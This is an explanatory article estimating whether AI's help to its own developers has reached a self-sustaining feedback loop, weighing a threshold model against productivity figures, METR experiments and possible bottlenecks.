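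People use the term *recursive self-improvement* for anything from AI being slightly useful to its developers to AI building its successors alone. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask, more precisely, when AI progress would show a *self-sustaining acceleration*, in which the growth rate would keep rising even if computing power, the number of researchers and all other outside inputs stayed the same.

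The feedback works in a loop. Better training methods produce more capable models, which help researchers find still better methods. Cunningham and colleagues measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests, and arrive at this condition:

return to research × gain in research effort per point × points gained from better methods > 1

Cunningham and colleagues put the return to research at 1, because the efficiency of training methods and the amount of research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The last term, the number of points that models gain when efficiency rises by a factor of e (about 2.7), is about 6.5. For the product to exceed 1, each point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 per cent. They estimate the actual figure at around 9 per cent, based on the gains that AI engineers have reported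 since coding agents appeared.

The product is then about 0.59. Suppose researchers make training 1 per cent more efficient. The more capable models that result eventually help them find another 0.59 per cent, which leads to a further 0.34 per cent, and so on. The total gain approaches a limit of 2.4 per cent. If each round produced more than the one before, the total would grow without limit.

A loop below the threshold can still speed up AI progress substantially. With these figures, and if nothing else changed, AI capabilities would eventually grow about 2.4 times as fast as without AI's help, or about 4.5 times as fast at 12 per cent per point. So acceleration alone does not show that AI progress has become self-sustaining. For instance, METR attributed most of the recent acceleration in Anthropic's internal index to the company's use of AI in research. But the estimates do not establish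 that the pace doubled, and a loop well below the threshold could have produced the increase.

The companies' own figures show much greater use of AI but are hard to convert into estimates of research progress. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company added to its software in May 2026. Anthropic's Marina Favaro and Jack Clark also report that each engineer added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

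Code output can rise eightfold without progress rising as much, and staff estimate smaller gains in their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues cite gains of 1.4 to 2 times in a METR survey of technical workers and about fourfold at Anthropic. Spread over 15 index points, a fourfold gain would be just under 10 per cent a point, and a twofold gain would be under 5 per cent. Meeting the 15 per cent threshold would require a gain of about eightfold.

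The threshold is also uncertain because it depends on how quickly training methods improve, and published estimates differ. The table assumes that research effort triples each year and leaves the rest of the calculation unchanged.

| Yearly improvement in training efficiency | Gain in research effort needed per point |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 10 times | 7% |

If efficiency improves tenfold each year, as one recent estimate suggests, the reported 9 per cent is already above the threshold. But OpenAI's 100-fold increase suggests that research effort may now be more than tripling each year. If effort grew fivefold while efficiency tripled, the threshold would be about 23 per cent. The finding that the loop is not yet self-sustaining is therefore a best guess, and Cunningham and colleagues describe their calibration as very rough.

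Direct tests of AI as a researcher have had mixed results. Models generally beat people who have 8 to 40 hours to work on an optimisation problem, but often fail at complex debugging. METR also studied a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, in which 82 improvements had made training 33 times faster. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, each 1 per cent of speedup took people about 16 hours of work and cost roughly $2,500. Six AI models could each spend up to $10,000, enough to pay people for a speedup of about 4 per cent, but had made only small contributions. The test was demanding because the models started from an already highly optimised program.

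Even if the loop became self-sustaining, it might not stay that way. If training involved two processes that each used half the computing power, and AI could improve only one of them, making that process ten times as efficient would reduce the total computing power needed from 100 units to 55. Even if that process needed no computing power at all, the total would fall only to 50. Progress would speed up, then stall until somebody improved the other process. A shortage of computing power for experiments could have the same effect. In 2024, by one estimate, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing power for experiments and 10 per cent for final training runs.

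The acceleration could also be narrow. AI might become much better at improving training methods, where a computer can measure the result, without improving as quickly at most other work. Researchers would then see very fast progress while the wider economy changed little. In METR's *Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), two of the paper's authors say they do not find the evidence for any of these bottlenecks overwhelming and cannot rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

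The next 15 index points should help to show whether AI is about to take off. If computing power and efficiency keep growing at their historical rates, models will gain those points in about a year, by late 2027. Research productivity would rise about 3.6-fold in that time if each point adds 9 per cent, and about eightfold if each adds 15 per cent. Companies could measure the gain by randomly giving some research teams newer models than others and comparing their results. If the gain is near the higher figure, and capabilities accelerate without faster growth in computing power or staff, the present will have been close to a turning point. If productivity rises no faster than before, or coding improves while research results do not, the claim that AI was about to take off will have been premature.
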